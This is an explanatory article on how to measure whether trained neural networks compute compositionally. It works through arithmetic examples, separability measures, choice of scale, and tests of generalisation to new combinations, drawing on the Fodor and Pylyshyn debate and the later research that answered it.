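# Measuring partial compositionality in trained neural networks

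## What it means for a network to be partly compositional

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following steps written by a programmer. Researchers often train networks on tasks that follow a rule, such as arithmetic, but a network can do well on such a task without applying the rule. Suppose two networks both answer 2 when given the expression (1+3)/2. The first has stored 2 as the answer to that exact string of symbols, as in a lookup table. The second adds 1 and 3 to get 4 and then halves it, but nobody could distinguish the two networks by this answer alone.

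A compositional network works out the value of each part of the input and combines those values by the task's rule, whereas a holistic network maps each whole input to its answer without working out the parts. If the rule treats 1+3 as a unit within a larger expression, then 1+3 is a constituent of that expression, and its value, 4, is a partial result.

Both networks could work by looking up stored answers. With the digits 1 to 9, there are 729 expressions of the form (a+b)/c, and the holistic network needs one entry for each. A compositional network could store 81 sums and 153 quotients (17 possible totals divided by each of nine divisors), for 234 entries in all. It is compositional because it uses the same entry, 4 divided by 2, for (1+3)/2, (2+2)/2 and (3+1)/2.

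A network can also fall anywhere between these two extremes. One network might compute the sum for most expressions but store answers for a few that were common in training. Another might always compute the sum, but with a result that depends slightly on the divisor, so that its value for 1+3 is slightly different in (1+3)/2 than in (1+3)/5. In *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems*, Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) described the same two extremes and expected the trained networks they examined to lie somewhere between them.

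### Vectors, layers and attention

A network works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the output to the next layer. Training compares the network's answers with the correct ones over many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. Nothing in this procedure specifies what "+" means. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations, and the vector of activations for an input or a symbol at a given layer is called a representation.

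Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer that reads (1+3)/2 one character at a time holds seven vectors side by side, one for each symbol, and refines all of them layer by layer. The step that lets one symbol's vector take in information from the others is attention, which Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, explain for readers outside machine learning. At each position the network multiplies the current vector by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key (multiply entry by entry, then add) measures how well the two match. A function named softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the average of all the value vectors under those weights:

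$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the positions, and d is the number of entries in a key.

Suppose the query at "+" matches the keys at 1 and 3 equally well and no others. The position of "+" then receives half of each value vector. If those vectors encode a digit as a length along some direction, their average has length 2, and a later step can double it to get the sum.

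Each layer adds its output to the vector already at a position, called the residual stream, instead of overwriting it. Information moves between positions only through attention, which can draw any information from any position it has access to. The vector at "+" may therefore contain the sum 4, the addends 1 and 3, and some trace of the 2 on the other side of the division sign. If the sum is stored at "+", that is a result of training, because the architecture does not reserve that position for it.

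### The principle of compositionality

Compositionality is a much older idea than neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004, revised 2025) gives the usual definition, that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. Philosophers often credit the logician Gottlob Frege with this principle, but his former student Rudolf Carnap was the first to state it explicitly.

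In arithmetic the meaning of an expression is simply its value, and the principle holds without exception, which is why the 2021 study by Russin and colleagues used arithmetic in place of English. Writing v for value,

v[(a+b)/c] = v[a+b] / v[c].

The right-hand side depends on a and b only through the value of a+b, so replacing 1+3 with 2+2 changes nothing downstream. Natural language has exceptions, such as "kick the bucket", whose meaning has nothing to do with buckets. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) argues from such exceptions that compositionality is better treated as a matter of degree than as a property that a system has or lacks.

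Two abilities usually serve as signs of compositionality. The first, systematicity, is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. People who understand "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" can generally understand "the dog is awake". Similarly, a systematic network trained on (1+3)/2 and (2+6)/4 should be able to evaluate (1+3)/4, even if it is a held-out combination, meaning that its parts appeared in training but never together in that way. How far systematicity extends in English is debatable. One question, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch". This is less of a problem with digits, because any digit can go in any position, except zero as the divisor.

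Productivity, in its older and broader sense, is the ability to understand expressions one has never encountered. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that many authors now reserve the word for the ability to handle unbounded inputs, which in practice means inputs longer than any in training, such as ((1+3)/2+5)/7. This narrower sense distinguishes productivity from systematicity. A compositional network can still fail on longer inputs because each operation needs the result of the one nested inside it, and a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of sequential steps.

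### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

These two abilities are the basis of the best-known argument against neural networks as models of the mind, which Fodor and Pylyshyn made in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They compared a native speaker with someone who has memorised an enormous phrase book. One can learn any page of a phrase book without the others, so its owner might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" always understands "the girl loves John" too. A symbolic system accounts for this because it builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network does not, because its units and weighted connections do not require the states for the two thoughts to share any parts. They granted that a network can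 implement a symbolic system, but argued that the symbolic system would then be the explanation and the network only the hardware.

The reply is partly logical but mostly empirical. The 2024 review by Russin and colleagues recounts the philosopher David Chalmers's logical objection that the argument rests on features all networks share, so it would also rule out networks that implement symbolic systems, even though both sides accept such networks. The empirical reply is that a network that begins without constituents may acquire them by learning. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a transformer on a stream of small invented languages and reported systematicity comparable to people's. In these languages, some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as repeating or swapping. Griffiths, Lake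 and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that modern networks in general show compositionality comparable to humans' when both are held to the same empirical standards, but concede that a gap remains.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the best of Lake and Baroni's models on 100 new strings in the same miniature language, each under every assignment of words to colours. The model was always right on 51 strings, always wrong on 25 and sometimes right on the other 24. It could learn a rule that repeats a disc from two to eight times, the range in its training, but not one that repeats it nine times. Nobody has given these strings to people, so the comparison with humans is incomplete, but the model's results fit neither of the imaginary networks. A bare lookup table would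 have no answer for a new string, and a network that had the rule would not get a quarter of them wrong every time.

The two camps are also partly answering different questions. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why minds are systematic without exception. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the point with a language of just four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker who has memorised the list behaves with perfect systematicity, but the list does not explain why every speaker should have all four. Whether a particular trained network works compositionally is a narrower question, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument leaves it open, since they allowed that a network could. Griffiths and colleagues expect today's networks to fall somewhere between implementing symbols and doing without them, and think that finding out where will require tools that examine the networks' internals.

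### Task, behaviour, representations and computation

*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) attributes part of the deadlock to researchers meaning different things when they call a model compositional. They use the word in at least four senses.

- A compositional task is one whose correct answers obey the principle of compositionality. This is a fact about the task, whatever system performs it.
- Compositional behaviour is a pattern of answers that follows the rule on held-out combinations as well as on familiar inputs.
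- Compositional representations are vectors that carry the parts and the partial results in a form that one can separate. In the example from *Break It Down* (2023), a system represents a blue circle compositionally if it can entertain blue without circle and circle without blue.
- Compositional computation is the route itself: the network works out the partial results and uses them to reach its answer.

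Others have made some of these distinctions. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) separates a model's behaviour on compositional tasks from the model's structure. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) separates representations from the operations that act on them, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did in 1988. The separation matters because none of the first three properties guarantees the next.

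The holistic network answers (1+3)/2 correctly even though the task is fully compositional. If training left that expression out, the network has no entry for it and fails, so good performance on familiar inputs does not show that a network behaves compositionally. If training covered all 729 expressions, no test on those expressions can separate the two networks. The philosopher Gareth Evans made the same observation about a toy language with ten names and ten predicates. A speaker might know 20 word meanings and a rule, or 100 separate facts, and would say the same things either way. Evans proposed introducing a new name in one sentence and seeing whether the speaker understands it in others. This only works if the tester knows what the speaker has met before, so Vegner and colleagues doubt that anyone can establish systematicity in large models whose training data are not public.

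Success on new combinations still does not guarantee compositional representations. Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, notes that some generalisation relies on similarity rather than rules. Suppose the holistic network, when it has no entry for an expression, averages the answers stored for the nearest neighbours. For (1+4)/2, it averages the 2 stored for (1+3)/2 and the 3 stored for (1+5)/2, and gives the correct answer, 2.5, without computing 1+4. This works because the answer rises in equal steps with the second digit. It fails when the neighbours differ in the divisor. For (1+3)/2, the answers to (1+3)/1 and (1+3)/3 average about 2.67, but the correct answer is 2. A test that held out only the added digits would have wrongly classified this network as compositional.

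Real tests can also leave open whether a network is composing or remembering. Woydt and colleagues found that 179 of the 200 validation episodes for Lake and Baroni's model used a set of operations present among the 100,000 training episodes, ignoring which words and colours stood for what. Memory for whole patterns of operations could therefore explain much of the model's success, though the overlap does not show that it did.

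The last gap, between representations and computation, is the easiest to overlook. Even a holistic network has to take in the digits to find the right entry, so at some point its vectors carry the 1 and the 3. A probe, a small model trained to read a quantity out of a network's vectors, can then recover 4 by adding the digits itself, even though the network never added them. Vegner and colleagues describe a less artificial case, in which Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer in 2024 on numerical tasks built by recombining a few hidden variables. The researchers could decode those variables from the network's activations, but on combinations outside the training range, the network did not use them and failed. It succeeded only when they added another network that took the decoded variables as input.

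Wrong answers are also an unreliable guide to whether a network computes compositionally. A network that computes 1+3 as 5 and then halves it will answer 2.5, which is wrong even though the network reached it compositionally. Another network might compute the 4 correctly and pass it to a division step that training never got right for the divisor 7. A network can thus be compositional to different degrees in its answers, its vectors and the way it computes.

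## Choosing the rule, the parts and the scale

To measure how compositional a network is, a researcher must choose a rule, the parts it applies to, and the ways those parts may combine. Without these choices, almost any network counts as fully compositional, even one that stores all 729 answers.

### Why the bare definition excludes nothing

The usual definition only requires the meaning of a whole to be some function of the meanings of its parts. Zadrozny (1994), in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved that any assignment of meanings can be recast to meet this requirement. Write m(s) for the meaning of an expression s, and let m be as arbitrary as you like. Zadrozny gives each expression a new meaning, μ(s), which is a table. One entry pairs s with its old meaning, so the old meaning is always recoverable. The other entries cover everything that can follow s. For each such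 expression t, the table pairs μ(t) with the new meaning of s and t joined together. To combine two meanings, one simply looks up the second in the first:

$$\mu(s.t)=\mu(s)(\mu(t)),\qquad \mu(s)(s)=m(s)$$

Zadrozny's example is "high seas", which means the open sea and has nothing to do with height. The table for "high" has separate entries for "wall" and "seas" that need not have anything in common, so "high seas" is formally as compositional as "high wall".

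The same trick works for a network. Suppose the vector for 1+3 records both digits, and later layers use that vector and the divisor, 2, to look up one of 729 stored answers. The answer is a function of the "meaning" of 1+3 and the meaning of 2, so this lookup table satisfies the definition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this "state compositionality", meaning that a compositional analysis is possible in principle, whether or not the system computes that way.

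Critics replied that the theorem is true but uninformative. Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, uses an equivalent definition, under which meanings are compositional if replacing parts with others that have the same meaning never changes the meaning of the whole. A counterexample therefore needs two parts with the same meaning, so if every expression has a different meaning, the meanings are automatically compositional. Westerståhl gets this result in one line by defining each expression's new meaning as the expression paired with its old meaning. Zadrozny's tables also give every expression a different meaning, and Westerståhl objects that nobody has given a reason to think the meanings really differ.

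Lappin and Zadrozny (2000), in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, answer that a compositional account must give two expressions different meanings if they behave differently in even one context. They also construct a version of μ that gives the same meaning to expressions that are interchangeable in every context. They argue that requiring intuitive synonyms to share a meaning adds a constraint that the definition does not contain.

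For a network trained on arithmetic, the experimenter can simply add that constraint and require the network to treat 1+3 and 2+2 alike.

### Restricting the function and the parts

Zadrozny's own remedy is to restrict the combining function to a stated class, and numerals show how much this matters. If we split a numeral into its last digit, D, and everything before it, N, the formula 10N + D always gives the right value. For example, 752 = 10 × 75 + 2. If we split off the first digit instead, its contribution depends on the length of the rest, because the 7 in 75 counts for 70 but the 7 in 752 counts for 700. Zadrozny proves that no polynomial (a formula built from addition and multiplication) in the values of these two parts is right for all numerals. With D as the first digit and N as the rest, 10N + D still assigns a value to every numeral, but it moves the first digit to the end, so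 75 comes out as 57.

The restriction also has to be tight, because every experiment tests only a finite list of inputs, and some polynomial will fit any finite list of values if its powers can be as high as necessary. Zadrozny notes that if the formula can contain no powers or products of the two parts, three values are enough to determine it for numerals split at the last digit, and to show that no such formula exists for numerals split at the first. Similarly, a second network trained to combine the parts can match almost anything if it is large enough, so a match provides little information about the network under study.

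The definition also leaves the choice of parts open. In *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, Zadrozny points out that one could assign meanings to letters so that the meaning of every sentence is a function of its letters. To rule this out, Zadrozny proposes accepting only the simplest semantics that obeys the principle of compositionality. Complexity-based definitions of compositionality take a similar approach.

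Even sensible choices of rule and parts can conflict in arithmetic. A network could evaluate (1+3)/2 by halving 1 and 3 separately and adding the results, 0.5 and 1.5. This method combines parts by a valid rule but never produces 4, so an experimenter who looked only for 4 would wrongly conclude that the network was holistic. A score therefore applies only to a particular rule and list of parts.

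### Additive separability

The simplest restriction is to allow only addition. A response f to two parts a and b is additively separable if

$$f(a,b)=g(a)+h(b)$$

for some functions g and h. Each part then makes the same contribution whatever the other part is. Medieval logicians held a similar view of meaning. Pagin and Westerståhl, in their survey *Compositionality*, quote John Buridan's fourteenth-century principle that a complex expression signifies the sum of what its non-logical terms signify. Their objection is that "All A's are B's" and "All B's are A's" would then mean the same. Likewise, (1+3)/2 and (1+2)/3 contain the same symbols but have the values 2 and 1. The formula above avoids this problem because g and h can differ, so a 3 can contribute one amount as an addend and another as a divisor.

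Suppose a network gives these responses to four coloured shapes.

| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 3 |
| Blue | 4 | 6 |

Changing a circle to a square adds 2 for either colour, and changing red to blue adds 3 for either shape. The responses are additively separable. Now change the response to the blue square from 6 to 10. A square adds 2 to a red shape but 6 to a blue one. The difference between these effects is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects:

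$$10-3-4+1=4$$

We can express this as a share of the total variation. The four responses 1, 3, 4 and 10 have a mean of 4.5, and their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 11.25. The best additive approximation gives 0 for the red circle, 4 for the red square, 5 for the blue circle and 9 for the blue square. It misses each response by 1, so its average squared error is 1. The unexplained share is 1/11.25, or about 9%. Colour accounts for 6.25 of the remaining variance and shape for 4.

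An interaction of 4 is larger than the effect of colour or shape in the original table, even though the share is only 9%. An average over many inputs can hide a large deviation on one combination. The share also depends on how often each combination appears in the test set, so two shares are comparable only if they come from the same inputs.

### Separability through a partial result

Addition is too strict a standard for most rules. A response to three parts is separable through a partial result if

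$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=g(h(x_1,x_2),x_3)$$

Here h computes the partial result and g uses it. With h fixed as the sum x₁+x₂, the first two digits can affect the response only through their total, so 1+3 and 2+2 are interchangeable. Fixing h matters because it could otherwise be 10x₁+x₂, which turns 1+3 into 13 and 2+2 into 22. That number preserves both digits, so a lookup table would pass again.

The definition also has to apply at the level of the constituent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a global principle, on which the meaning of an expression is determined by its whole structure and the meanings of all its constituents, from a local one, which uses only the immediate constituents. If the experimenter checked only single digits, every network would pass, because no two digits have the same value and so none can be exchanged. An informative test exchanges constituents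 one level up, such as 1+3 and 2+2, which have the same value.

A perfect evaluator of (x₁+x₂)/x₃ is separable through the sum, since it adds and then divides, but it is not additively separable, because the effect of changing the divisor depends on the sum. Changing the divisor from 1 to 2 lowers the answer by 1 when the sum is 2, but by 5 when the sum is 10. Over all 729 expressions with digits from 1 to 9, the best additive approximation leaves about 10% of the variance in the correct answers unexplained. By that measure, the perfect evaluator appears slightly less compositional than the altered responses to the coloured shapes.

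### The choice of scale

Whether a response is additive also depends on the scale. If the blue square's response were 12 instead of 10, blue would multiply the response by 4 and a square shape would multiply it by 3. Logarithms turn products into sums (log(ab) = log a + log b), so the logarithms of 1, 3, 4 and 12 are exactly additive even though the responses are not.

Logarithms only partly help with the running example. Since

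$$\log\frac{x_1+x_2}{x_3}=\log(x_1+x_2)-\log x_3$$

the logarithm of the answer is additive in the sum and the divisor, but x₁ and x₂ now interact. No rescaling that preserves the order of the answers makes all three digits additive. To see why, keep the divisor at 1. Raising one addend by 1 must have the same effect whatever the other addend is, which forces the new scale to have equal steps from 2 to 18. On such a scale, though, changing the divisor from 1 to 2 lowers an 8 by four steps and a 4 by only two, so the sum and the divisor interact.

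In a two-by-two table, an order-preserving rescaling can remove any interaction in which neither part's effect changes direction. For example, relabeling 10 as 6 removes the interaction from the responses 1, 3, 4 and 10. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that no such rescaling can remove crossing effects, because they depend on the order of the values, which rescaling preserves. If the responses were 1, 3, 4 and 2, a square would raise the response to red and lower the response to blue on every order-preserving scale. In larger tables, rescaling can remove an interaction only if further conditions hold, which is why it fails in the arithmetic example even though no effect there changes direction.

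Geneticists have found that the choice of scale can decide the result of a large study. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, analysed data from about 300,000 people in the UK Biobank. With height in centimetres, genetic scores for height had significantly different effects in men and women (p = 2×10⁻²⁹). On a logarithmic scale, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.09). A genetic variant that makes everyone 1% taller adds more centimetres to men because they are already taller. For testosterone, the differences in genetic effects between men and women largely remained on every scale the researchers tried. Across 32 traits, taking logarithms removed 23% of the significant interactions with sex, and some power transformation removed 46%.

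The scale with the smallest interaction is not always the right one. *To transform or not to transform* gives an example in which younger adults respond in 600 or 700 milliseconds, depending on the preceding word, and older adults in 780 or 910. The word changes the response time by 100 milliseconds in the younger group and 130 in the older group, but by the same ratio in both, so the interaction disappears on a logarithmic scale. If the study is about how long mental steps take, milliseconds are the natural unit and the 30-millisecond difference is real.

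A researcher can measure a network's output as raw scores for each possible answer or as the probabilities that softmax computes from them. Even if two parts each add a fixed amount to a score, their effects on the probability interact, because a probability already near 1 can barely rise. *Discourse on measurement* describes the same pattern in memory research, where influences with additive effects on memory strength interact in the probability of recall. An experimenter who tries several scales and reports only the most additive one will overstate how separable the network is, so it is better to fix the scale in advance or report the results on every scale tried.

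### Variation among equal partial results

Separability through a partial result needs a share of its own. Put inputs in the same group if they have the same partial result and the same remaining parts. In the running example, (1+3)/2, (2+2)/2 and (3+1)/2 form one group. If the computation is separable through the sum, responses within a group are identical. The unexplained share is the variation that remains within groups:

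$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{average variance within groups}}{\text{variance across all inputs}}$$

Suppose a network answers 1.8 for (1+3)/2, 2.2 for (2+2)/2, 2.8 for (1+5)/2 and 3.2 for (3+3)/2. Grouped by sum, the answers have means of 2 and 3, and each answer is 0.2 away from its group's mean. The variance within groups is 0.04, about 14% of the total variance of 0.29. The sums 2 and 18 cannot contribute anything because each has only one expression, 1+1 and 9+9 respectively.

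The share does not measure accuracy, so it is only useful alongside a measure of whether the answers are right. A network that ignores the addends and repeats the divisor is still separable through the sum. Pagin and Westerståhl note the extreme case in linguistics, where compositionality holds trivially if all expressions have the same meaning. For the equivalent network, which always gives the same answer, the share is zero divided by zero.

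Applying this share to answers has a more serious problem. A lookup table with 729 correct entries also answers 2 for both (1+3)/2 and (2+2)/2, so it gets a perfect score of zero. One can instead apply the same formula to the network's vectors, summing the variances of their components. If the network is a lookup table, its vectors for 1+3 and 2+2 must differ somewhere, because it uses them to find different entries.

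However, vectors can vary for harmless reasons. A residual stream can hold the sum 4 together with traces of the digits 1 and 3. If later layers ignore the traces, the computation is separable through the sum even though the vectors for 1+3 and 2+2 differ. If later layers use them, the computation resembles what Pagin and Westerståhl call recursive semantics, in which each step can use the original expressions as well as their meanings. Then 1+3 and 2+2 need not be interchangeable. The share is the same either way, so one has to intervene on the vectors to tell which is happening.

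### Whether the spectrum is a single line

Networks can't be placed on a single line from holistic to compositional without first specifying a rule, because the two shares can rank the same pair of networks in opposite orders. A perfect evaluator of (x₁+x₂)/x₃ has a share of zero through the sum and an additive share of about 10%. A network that computes 2x₁+x₂−x₃ has an additive share of zero, but its share through the sum is positive because it gives different outputs for 1+3 and 3+1.

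A single network's score can also vary with the layer and the rule. Its vectors may keep the two addends separate at an early layer and hold only their total at a later one. The network may be separable for the rule that divides each addend first and entangled for the rule that adds first. A complete score would be reported with the rule, the parts, the scale, the layer and the set of inputs. Networks that work very differently can have the same average over all of these.

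Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality*, avoid part of this problem by scoring individual inputs. They use Tree-LSTMs, networks that build a vector for each bracketed part of an expression and pass it up to the next level. They compare an unrestricted network with one whose connections between levels carry less information. A network needs to pass up only the value of an ordinary constituent, so the restriction should do little harm. The inputs whose representations change most under the restriction seem to need more than local composition.

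### When the correct answer is entangled

To test the method, Dankers and Titov added exceptions to arithmetic. Their expressions contained brackets, additions, subtractions and whole numbers from −10 to 10. In 12% of the training examples, a 0 in the right-hand branch of the whole expression stood for the leftmost number in that expression. Under this rule, 10−(5+0) means 10−(5+10), and 3−(5+0) means 3−(5+3). The constituent 5+0 therefore has no fixed value and cannot be exchanged for 4+1.

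Early in training, all the networks treated 0 as an ordinary zero. Networks with little or no restriction later learned the exceptions, but strongly restricted ones did not, and their errors on the exceptions were disproportionately large. So making a network more separable made it worse at the task. To handle the exceptions, a network has to keep information about individual numbers past the point where their sum would normally be enough.

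Natural language has exceptions of this kind too. One response is to treat an idiom as a single part, so that "kick the bucket" has its own entry, just as "die" does. This works up to a point. The idiom takes the ordinary past tense, as in "John kicked the bucket yesterday", but Pagin and Westerståhl note that the idiomatic meaning is lost in "The bucket was kicked by John yesterday". Other idioms are less fixed. In "pull legal strings", an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, "legal" systematically modifies one piece of the idiom, although a fully compositional account seems unlikely to work. Another problem with listing whole expressions as single parts is that, with enough entries, each of the 729 arithmetic expressions could be its own part, and the lookup table would again count as compositional.

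An early dispute about exceptions in neural networks concerned the English past tense. Most verbs add "-ed", but "go" becomes "went". Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, trained one network on both sorts of verb, with no separate component for the rule. They started with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network then began to add the regular ending to irregular verbs it had previously got right, much as children say "goed". Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a system could behave as if it followed a rule without containing one.

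Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, objected that the network produced forms no English speaker would, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail". They also pointed out that "ring" and "wring" sound the same but have the past tenses "rang" and "wrung", so a network that receives only the sound of a verb cannot get both right. In their view, a rule handles regular verbs and memory handles irregular ones. The two sides disagreed about the mechanism, but both needed one in which verb and tense interact, because without that interaction a speaker would say "goed" instead of "went".

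An unexplained share of zero is therefore the right target only if the task has no exceptions under the chosen rule. A better target is the unexplained share of the correct answers under the same measure. For (x₁+x₂)/x₃, this is zero if the rule goes through the sum x₁+x₂ and about 10% on the additive measure. For the past tense it is above zero, and how far above depends on how many irregular verbs the test includes. The network's answers still have to be compared with the correct ones verb by verb, because a network that produces "goed" and an irregular past tense for "talk" could have the same total share as one that gets both verbs right.

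## Testing behaviour on new combinations

The most direct way to find out whether a network has learned a rule is to train it on some combinations of parts and test it on others. The researcher lists the parts and the rule, chooses which combinations to hold out, and checks that every part still occurs in training. It is best to report accuracy separately for each kind of novelty, because a single average can hide which kinds the network fails on. For (a+b)/c, an input can be new in at least four ways.

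| What is new | Held out | Kept in training |
|---|---|---|
| The addends | (1+3)/4 and (3+1)/4 | (2+2)/4, and 1+3 with other divisors |
| The division | every expression that divides 4 by 4 | 4 with other divisors, and other totals divided by 4 |
| A digit's position | every expression with 7 as the divisor | 7 as an addend |
| The length | ((1+3)/2+5)/7 | expressions with three digits |

New pairs of addends are the fairest test of whether the network computes the sum as an intermediate step. The test has to hold out both orders of each pair, since a network that ignores order could answer (1+3)/4 from (3+1)/4 without adding. A new division tests whether the division step generalises. If training never contained 4 divided by 4, the compositional network with two small lookup tables, one for sums and one for quotients, fails because it has no entry for that division, even though it works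 out every partial result. A network that handles new addends but not new divisions may therefore be composing correctly, with a lookup table for its division step.

A random split contains very unequal numbers of these cases. If a researcher sets aside a random fifth of the 729 expressions, only about six of the 146 test expressions, on average, involve a division that isn't in the training set. A network could therefore score 96% while getting every new division wrong.

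### Combinations that only look new

A held-out combination may also be equivalent to one in the training set. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of six letters. One function sorts the letters and another picks the most frequent one. Sorting doesn't change which letter is most frequent, so "sort, then pick" and "pick, then sort" always give the same output.

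When no test sequence had an equivalent in training, networks trained only on final answers scored close to zero. Their accuracy rose to roughly 80% as the share of test sequences with an equivalent in training rose to 100%. In another experiment, the functions were random one-to-one letter substitutions, which produced no equivalent sequences, and the same kind of network scored 0% at every length from two to six functions. Networks also trained to write out the result of each function remained nearly perfect.

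These results depend on the threshold for treating two sequences as equivalent. Pruthi and colleagues linked two sequences if their outputs matched on at least 1% of 1,000 random strings. When they raised the threshold to 95%, accuracy on the supposedly unmatched sequences was 84%, because many of them still agreed with a training sequence on a large share of strings.

They argue that a combination is new only if it computes something that no training combination computes. By that standard, (1+3)/4 is not new if training contained (2+2)/4, since both divide 4 by 4. But separability through the sum requires recognising that 1+3 and 2+2 are interchangeable, so this case is worth testing too, as long as its score is kept separate from the score on new divisions.

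Accuracy also fell steadily as the positions of the functions in the test sequences diverged from their positions in training, including in networks that wrote out each step. For the same reason, a network trained on 7 only as an addend may fail when 7 is a divisor.

### Measuring the distance between training and test

A task with hundreds of rules has too many kinds of novelty to list by hand. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) therefore measures the novelty of the parts and the novelty of their combinations separately. Its dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions, contains 239,357 English questions, many of them about films, which the network has to translate into database queries. A program generated the questions and recorded the rules it used. The individual rules are the "atoms", and groups of rules applied together are the "compounds".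 If training contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Who produced Inception?" has familiar atoms but a new compound.

Let p_k be the share of compound k in the training set and q_k its share in the test set. The divergence between the two sets is

$$D=1-\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\,q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For atoms, Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5, which treats the training and test sets alike. For compounds they set it to 0.1, so that the divergence depends mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. Suppose two compounds each make up half of the test set, but 99% and 1% of the training set. The compound divergence is about 0.13. Removing the rarer compound from training raises it to 0.46. With α at 0.5, the same change would raise the divergence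 from 0.23 to 0.29.

An algorithm then assigned questions to the two sets to maximize compound divergence, which reached about 0.7, while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. An LSTM (an older design that reads symbols one at a time) and two kinds of transformer scored 97% to 99% on random splits but only 15% to 19% on these splits. A typical error was to leave out part of the question, such as the word "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?"

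Across all the splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy. The test questions in the hardest splits were also somewhat longer than the training questions, but differences in length accounted for only 11% to 22% of the variation.

For a partly compositional network, the whole curve of accuracy against divergence is the useful result. A network that applied the rules perfectly would have a flat curve. On a simpler dataset of navigation commands, such as "turn left twice and jump", the accuracy of the same three designs stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2, then fell to between 1% and 6% at the maximum. Keysers and colleagues recommend choosing training settings on a random split, because tuning them on the high-divergence split would leak information about the test. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) extends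 the method to data not generated by a program, and requires only that every atom occur at least once in training.

### Five tests of compositional behaviour

Accuracy on new combinations is only one sign of compositionality. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues turned five ideas from linguistics and philosophy into separate tests. They compared an LSTM, a convolutional network (which combines neighbouring symbols within small windows) and a transformer, each trained to edit strings by following nested instructions. The instruction "repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C, while "echo A B C" repeats only the last letter. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the tests can be applied to any network.

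| Test | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity, synonym in all contexts | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Substitutivity, synonym only in single-function inputs | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation | 68% | 79% | 88% |

To test systematicity, the researchers held out four pairs of adjacent functions, such as "swap repeat". Both functions in each pair still appeared in training, but never next to each other in that order. The transformer's accuracy ranged from 53% on "swap repeat" to 80% on two of the other pairs. One explanation is that the networks had learned common pairs of functions as single units, much as someone might learn "add, then halve" as one operation. Such a network still composes, but from larger parts than the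 researchers listed, and it fails when a pair is new. The functions in the held-out pairs were also slightly rarer in the altered training data, so the networks may have learned them less well.

In the productivity test, the training inputs contained up to eight functions and the test inputs at least nine. Longer inputs offer more chances to make a mistake, so the researchers compared this transformer with one that had also trained on long inputs. The second transformer did better at every number of functions, which shows that the first did worse partly because it lacked practice with long inputs. A network's limit on sequential steps can also lower its score on this test, even if the network is compositional.

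To test substitutivity, the researchers invented synonyms for four functions and counted how often a network gave the same answer after the swap, whether or not that answer was right. In the harder version, the transformer's answers matched 90% of the time, but two answers can match simply because both are correct. When at least one of the two was wrong, they matched only 34% of the time. A network that treated two words as the same would make the same mistakes with both. The same check can be used on arithmetic expressions with equal values, such as 1+3 and 2+2.

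The localism test compares a network's output for a whole expression with the output it reaches in stages. For (1+3)/2, the tester gives the network 1+3, substitutes its output into the expression, and runs the network on the result. A network that computes 1+3 as 5 passes, because it outputs 2.5 both ways. A lookup table with no wrong entries passes too, so agreement on wrong answers is again more informative than agreement on correct ones. A low score is also hard to interpret, because working in stages can produce unfamiliar inputs. The most common mistakes arose when a function had to act on more than five letters, and no string in the original data was longer than five.

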